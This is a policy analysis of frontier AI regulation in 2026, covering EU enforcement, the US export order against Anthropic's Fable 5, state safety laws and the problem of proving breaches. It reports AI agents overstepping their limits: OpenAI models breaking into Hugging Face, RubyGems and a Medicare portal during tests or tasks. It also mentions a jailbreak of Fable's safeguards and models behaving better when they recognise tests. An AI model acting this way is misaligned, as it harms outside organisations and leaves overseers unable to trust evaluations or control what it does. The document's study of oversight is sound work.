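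In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether the Office had sent new requests, because the subjects Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used) are the same as those of the August letters. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

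AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, so "investigating" is imprecise. Press reports up to mid-October describe no proceedings towards a fine, compulsory evaluation or order to withdraw a model. On 2 December, Mätzler still cited the August requests as the sign that active enforcement had begun, so the AI Office had probably not imposed a fine by then. It may have taken further steps in private.

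According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. This is the clearest breach to become public, and it would make a natural first case because a missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. OpenAI could object that the failure began before the Commission had any power to fine it.

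### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has previously enforced another new technology law from scratch, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, about two years after the case opened.

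The Commission also sent information requests under the DSA to 17 companies at once in January 2024, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). When it later questioned platforms about generative AI, it stressed that a request "does not prejudge potential further steps", the legal news service Out-Law News reported. Such a request is therefore weak evidence that the Commission will open a case.

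If the AI Office kept to the DSA's timetable, the Commission would open its first formal case around December 2026 and impose its first fine in late 2028, so it isn't late yet by that measure. It may be slower, because the DSA team was larger and had experience of competition cases, while the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On the other hand, the Office had already spent a year in talks with the companies it now supervises.

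The larger worry is that this pace is too slow for AI. A social media platform is much the same service after two years, but a frontier developer will have replaced its models several times. A fine in 2028 for a 2026 model would come after the public had already been exposed to the risk. For AI, the emergency measures and binding commitments probably matter more than the fines.

### How much can the record show so far?

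From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had legal duties that the AI Office had no formal power to enforce. Most of the relevant providers still signed the Code, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office held regular "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about their handling of systemic risks. But Euractiv reported that many companies published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, and OpenAI's incident report never arrived. Companies seem to have been least reliable about disclosures that others could use against them, though bad faith may not explain all of these failures.

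The Act's effect on safety is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Google disclosed a similar case in September. The duty to mitigate loss of control had applied for almost a year by July and did not prevent these incidents. But nobody knows how many there would have been without the Act, and the companies had their own safety policies before it applied.

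Since August, the AI Office has used its mildest power, requesting information, quickly and against many companies at once. It has not publicly tried to make a developer do something expensive that the developer opposes, so nobody can yet tell whether it would succeed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

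The Commission's defence is that dialogue is its "first tool of choice" and that it keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. This is reasonable up to a point, because a developer that improves its security after a private meeting makes the public safer much sooner than a court case would. But outsiders cannot tell whether such a meeting achieved anything. Published binding commitments would let them check, as would a public account of an evaluation in which officials had the same access as the developer's own staff, and either could come years before a fine.

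## What has the US government achieved without a statute?

Congress has not given any agency clear power to stop an unsafe frontier model. In 2026 the Trump administration still forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for more than two weeks, and got OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its own. The administration later persuaded six companies to promise outside audits.

### The June executive order

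The administration's interest began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have asked developers for 90 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware. He signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.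 Officials help choose those partners.

The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer can decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know what officials do when a model does badly.

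Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a stark contradiction between this clause and what the Commerce Department did ten days later. The two are probably legally compatible, because the clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, and section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, including export law.

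### Ninety minutes to comply

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

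Amazon researchers then found a narrower one, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a prompt that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

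At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

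Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. So the company knew the government was unhappy but had no written findings to answer.

### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

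The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their sign-off.

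The legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign national, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

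More fundamentally, using a model may not be an export at all. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the regulations, "releasing" technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the bureau said in 2016 that the mere ability to access technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

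The department could reply that a foreign developer can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it.

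Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives the government a better chance in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore qualify. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted whether existing law went that far.

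Anthropic, which had no quick, independent way to appeal, complied and negotiated. Part 756 of the regulations lets a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, who was Kessler. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action (50 U.S.C. § 4821), although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to rule.

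### What officials tested before they lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models.

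Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

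If that is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Lutnick said only that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. These promises may benefit the public more than the classifier, because they apply to future models and could help testers find problems before launch. But they are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic.

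### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

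The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to de facto licensing, because officials now decide when a model may come out and who gets it first. OpenAI might have agreed to a 12-day delay anyway, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. At the House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

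### Was the order against Anthropic justified?

Officials had some reason to act on 12 June. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious motive to invent a flaw. Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, so if Fable's safeguards failed, the public would have the abilities Anthropic wanted to keep from it. Sacks claimed the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. A mistaken pause would mean a few weeks of lost sales and disruption, while a serious cyberattack may be impossible to undo. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

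This argument is much weaker if the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked Fable what "normal defenders would ask AI". The government also left other models on the market that could do the same work. Nationality was a poor way to choose whom to block, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign criminals can. Rozenshtein adds that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

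Critics who suspect a political motive point to the government's earlier actions against Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March. A court temporarily blocked those sanctions, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter when it became public.

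The technical case for the order looks weak on the public evidence. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government has published nothing to rebut it. The government's motive is harder to judge. Officials restrained Anthropic's main rival within two weeks by delaying GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against a pure vendetta. They may have asked both companies to hold back and used export law against the one that refused. That would be more even-handed, but companies still wouldn't know what officials will ask for next.

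Officials tested Fable before its launch, but they had no clearance procedure and no public standard that it could pass or fail. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, nonetheless complains that the government had "cleared" it. Anthropic believes that treating every narrow jailbreak this way would halt nearly all new releases. In July, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

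### What an export control can't stop

The June letter showed that a national government can take a frontier model away from users worldwide within hours, if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer obeys. It would be much harder to recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

The letter also worked partly by accident. It barred only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans despite the jailbreak. It could also keep training a dangerous model and using it internally, as long as only US citizens and permanent residents had access. Export controls therefore do little about loss of control inside a company, and they give officials no power to demand evaluations or repairs except as a condition of a licence.

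The threat may also weaken with use. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing, so it had good reason to settle quickly. A company with more to lose from a long ban could challenge the department's reading of "export", and might win. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a review agency that must validate its findings independently and put them in writing, and whose restrictions lapse if it misses its deadlines. Anthropic also wants any blocking power to follow a statutory process. Designing that process to prevent political abuse is a separate problem.

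### The White House Accord

In September the administration turned from compulsion to promises. On the 29th, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments:

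- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

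This covers much more than the June order, since it starts during training and includes the model's own misbehaviour as well as misuse by others. But it contained no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies (SpaceX now represents Musk's side). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

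The companies write those minimum standards themselves and choose their own auditors, which raises doubts about independence. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

A signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that breaks its word risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The president's displeasure has been a real threat since June, but a ban on foreign users would be an ill-suited punishment for failing to hire an auditor.

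## Which standards can be written so that a breach can be proved?

Officials can fairly easily prove that a company missed a deadline, such as one for publishing a document, finishing a test or reporting an incident. Proving that a company took too much risk would be much harder, because nobody can yet measure the risk of a frontier model well. California and New York have mostly imposed duties whose breach is easier to prove, but they let each company decide much of what it has to do.

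### Models, companies or uses

Legislators first have to decide who or what a standard covers. Most frontier AI laws start with the model and set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold in the US state laws is 10^26, ten times the European one.

A compute threshold is less objective than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a drafter would have to settle before anyone could apply one. These include whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data, how to count a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether the law covers a smaller model built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. If the law left these questions open, a company near the threshold could choose the answers that keep it below.

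Training computation is also a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers if it computes for longer after the user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A legislature could instead regulate any model with dangerous abilities, but that would reward companies for not testing, as would a rule that only prohibited recklessness.

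Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is easier to check than a count of operations, and it changes more slowly. Regulating companies also lets a regulator address dangers that don't come from the model itself, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee. Nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or using.

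A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be easy to notice. The more serious objection is that a smaller firm might one day build a model that is well behind the frontier but can still help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

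The case for regulating uses is that harm often depends on the setting. A bank regulator knows more about unfair lending than an AI office does, and can usually identify a specific decision and victim. Regulating uses also leaves developers free to experiment. But a broad rule on uses can burden far more people than a rule on a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before it advertised a job on social media. Regulating uses is also the wrong way to address loss of control, because a model acquires its dangerous tendencies in training and its users can rarely detect them.

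Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on controlling developers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence today. Resilience means society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI, for instance through faster repair of software flaws or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

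This is persuasive for misuse, especially with models that anyone can download. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend massive spending on tougher infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread. But resilience takes years to build and gives developers no rule about when to stop. It limits the damage when a developer's precautions fail, but governments would still want a standard for those precautions.

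### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 later that spring, but the governor had not yet signed it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three.

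All three combine the triggers. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators originally set a threshold of $100 million in training costs but later adopted California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Revenue seems a poor choice because it would miss a start-up with rich investors that could spend billions on research before it sold anything, whereas a threshold based on spending would catch it.

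| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Passed in 2026 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The main duties are much the same. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the California Legislature. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its precautions, the security of its weights, its internal governance and its decisions about internal use. The company must review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report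 on the model's intended uses and risks. California shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois adds a duty to hire outside auditors.

These laws require more than publication. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the developer puts it in the framework.

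New York's legislature first passed a more ambitious bill, in June 2025, that would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final Act follows California's approach instead, but New York's Department of Financial Services can now write rules under it that could supply the missing detail without new legislation.

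Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce any record. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this model could not. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

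An enforcer could have settled most of that dispute quickly if the framework had been clearer. In court, OpenAI would have benefited from the ambiguity of a framework it wrote itself.

### One case under four standards

Suppose a developer plans ten safety tests for a new model. After the model passes six, managers let 500 engineers use it to write and run code on the company's network. The other four tests would have checked whether the model can break into outside systems and whether it hides what it is doing. Nothing has gone wrong so far. Whether the company has broken the law depends on the kind of standard the law sets.

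| Standard | What an enforcer must prove | How a developer could comply without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | What the framework promised, and that the company did something else | Promise little, or promise it vaguely |
| Take reasonable care | What a careful developer would have done, and that this one did less | Keep a good paper trail and copy the industry's habits |
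| Follow a prescribed procedure | That the company skipped a step | Run each test without trying hard to find a problem |
| Keep risk below a stated level | That the risk was above the level | Choose assumptions that produce a low estimate |

If the developer had to publish a framework and follow it, whether a breach could be proved would depend on the framework's wording. If the developer had promised to finish all ten tests before any internal use, an enforcer would need only the framework and the dates when testing finished and internal use began. But if the promise was of "appropriate testing", the developer would argue that six tests were appropriate.

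A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. In August 2025 xAI published a brief framework that required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone with the results could prove a breach of that limit. But a model that lied 49% of the time would have complied, and a duty to publish and follow the framework would not have made it more honest.

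Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account, which says the weaker document has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends this arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That may be sincere, since a company that had to treat every ambition as a legal duty would probably stop publishing its ambitions. But it means the enforceable document need not describe the company's best practice.

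The developer in the example could also drop the four tests from its framework on Monday, start using the model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later, because the state laws allow 30 days to publish an important change. Legislators could close this gap by letting any weaker promise take effect only after the developer has published it.

A duty of reasonable care is harder to evade. California's legislature passed one in 2024 in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and a draft Senate bill would create one nationally. To prove a breach in the example, the enforcer would need experts to testify that a careful developer finishes such tests before giving a model access to its network. If rivals also give models access before finishing the tests, the company will cite that as evidence that it took reasonable care.

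Courts don't have to accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have brought them a weather warning. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the judges could see that a radio was cheap and that it worked, and the barges had already been lost. AI safeguards are rarely so well understood. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages for critical harms caused by a company's carelessness, so in the example the attorney general could not have claimed damages until such harm had occurred.

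A breach is easy to prove when the rule prescribes a procedure. In the example, if a rule requires all ten tests before internal use, the four missing results prove the breach, whatever the managers believed. Writing the rule is the difficult part, because its drafters must know which ten tests matter and revise the list as models change. A developer can also pass a test of dangerous abilities by giving the model poor instructions, few tools and little computing time. A good rule would therefore set both the subject of each test and the minimum effort the developer must put into it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly prescribes a procedure.

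A limit on risk comes closest to what the public wants, but is the hardest standard to enforce. Suppose the law allows a model to attack an outside system in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1/10,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials (roughly 3/*p*), so a tester would need that many trials without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. A software company could run that many, but the trials have to resemble real work, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Testers cannot run such trials for a catastrophe that has never happened.

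The enforcer in the example would probably lose under this standard, because the four missing tests leave the risk unknown, which doesn't prove that it was above the limit. If the law instead required the developer to show that its risk is below the limit, the enforcer would probably win, because the missing evidence would itself be the breach.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Much depends on who bears the burden of proof, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from their misalignment was low. The argument is a chain of eight main claims, most with a probability expressed in words. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It is "very unlikely" that they are severely misaligned in every context without Anthropic noticing, and if they were, Anthropic would be "somewhat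 likely" to prevent the catastrophe. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

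The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, which makes the criticism more credible.

The evidence from METR's reviewers would help Anthropic if the law forbade high risk, but the same evidence would count against it if the law required developers to show that their risk was low. The reviewers' agreement also rests on the limits of Anthropic's models, and that reason will weaken as the company works to remove those limits.

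The evaluators had similar trouble with a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself and revised since its previous risk report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed this threshold, which is meant to give early warning of AI that automates research. A promise to act at a certain level of capability is hard to enforce if well-informed people cannot agree on whether a model has reached that level.

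More access may not resolve such disagreements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check their judgement.

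A more basic problem with capability tests is that models outgrow them. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In an earlier review, of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) took some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence but isn't available before a release.

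### What to require when no test settles the question

A regulator can still require evidence of a certain quality, even if it cannot specify the conclusion. It could require a developer to run named tests with a stated minimum of effort, record the results before it decides, explain in writing why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, and have a named executive sign. An enforcer could prove that any of these was missing, late or false. These requirements don't guarantee a good decision, but they make it much harder for executives to claim afterwards that they did not know about the risk, which matters if the law also punishes recklessness.

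A regulator can also require a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability to take the precautions that the ability would call for. The enforcer then has to prove only that the tests were inconclusive and the precautions were absent. In the earlier example, this rule would have kept the model off the company's network until the developer finished the four tests or isolated the model. Anthropic voluntarily followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

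The drawback is that if tests can no longer put an upper limit on what any new model can do, the rule treats every new model as dangerous, including many that are not. Developers would lose time and users would lose harmless features, as Fable's users did when Anthropic's new classifier began to block ordinary coding requests more often. These losses are probably acceptable for precautions that impose a small burden compared with the harm, such as better monitoring. The case for keeping a valuable model from the public indefinitely is much weaker.

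None of this helps if the duty begins only at release. On 15 July Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it calls Model 2, which it rates as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A rule that applied only at release would have covered Mythos 5 but not Model 2. The state laws are a little better because they require a large developer's framework to address internal use, and California also requires regular summaries of the developer's assessments of the risk from that use. But the public report on an individual model is due only when the developer releases it, and Calvin's complaint about Anthropic suggests that a framework can address internal use without binding anyone.

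Outsiders can assess a developer's internal use of a model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports a pilot of such an assessment, covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is harder to specify when a duty to assess begins. Developers have to run a model to test it, so they could not obey a rule that required every test before any use.

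The model's permissions would make a better trigger. A rule could require the developer to finish its tests before the model gets open internet access, before it can change the company's working code, or before anyone outside the testing team uses it. An enforcer could prove a breach from access records. In the example, the 500 engineers' use of the model would be enough to prove a breach, since the company could hardly describe them all as testers.

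## How can a regulator see what happens inside a developer?

Officials can enforce a rule on internal use only if they can find out how a developer uses its models. Regulators mostly depend on the developer to tell them which models it is training, which tests it dropped, what went wrong last week and what it plans to do next. Two incidents in 2026 showed how much less regulators know than developers. In one, the developer itself took almost two months to notice what its agent had done.

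### Who knew about the break-ins, and when

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI models broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. By then it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, which Tom's Hardware counted as ten days after the weekend of the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had also discovered the activity, but did not say when.

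Outsiders then depended on what the two companies chose to publish. By late July, Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI had released seven bullet points, a difference Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions, because its enforcement powers began 12 days after the post. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty to report on models at release would not have covered it.

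Australia's government waited much longer. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Most of the dates below come from government documents tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

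| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | Nobody yet: OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, in their daily check of the inbox |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |
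| 23 September | The public |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The government also lost time, because its staff took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

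### What a duty to report incidents would have changed

OpenAI's email reached the Australian government 84 days after the breach, which OpenAI apparently didn't know about for the first 55 days. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Meeting that deadline would have been a real improvement, but it would have removed less than a third of the delay. To remove the rest, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice a break-in.

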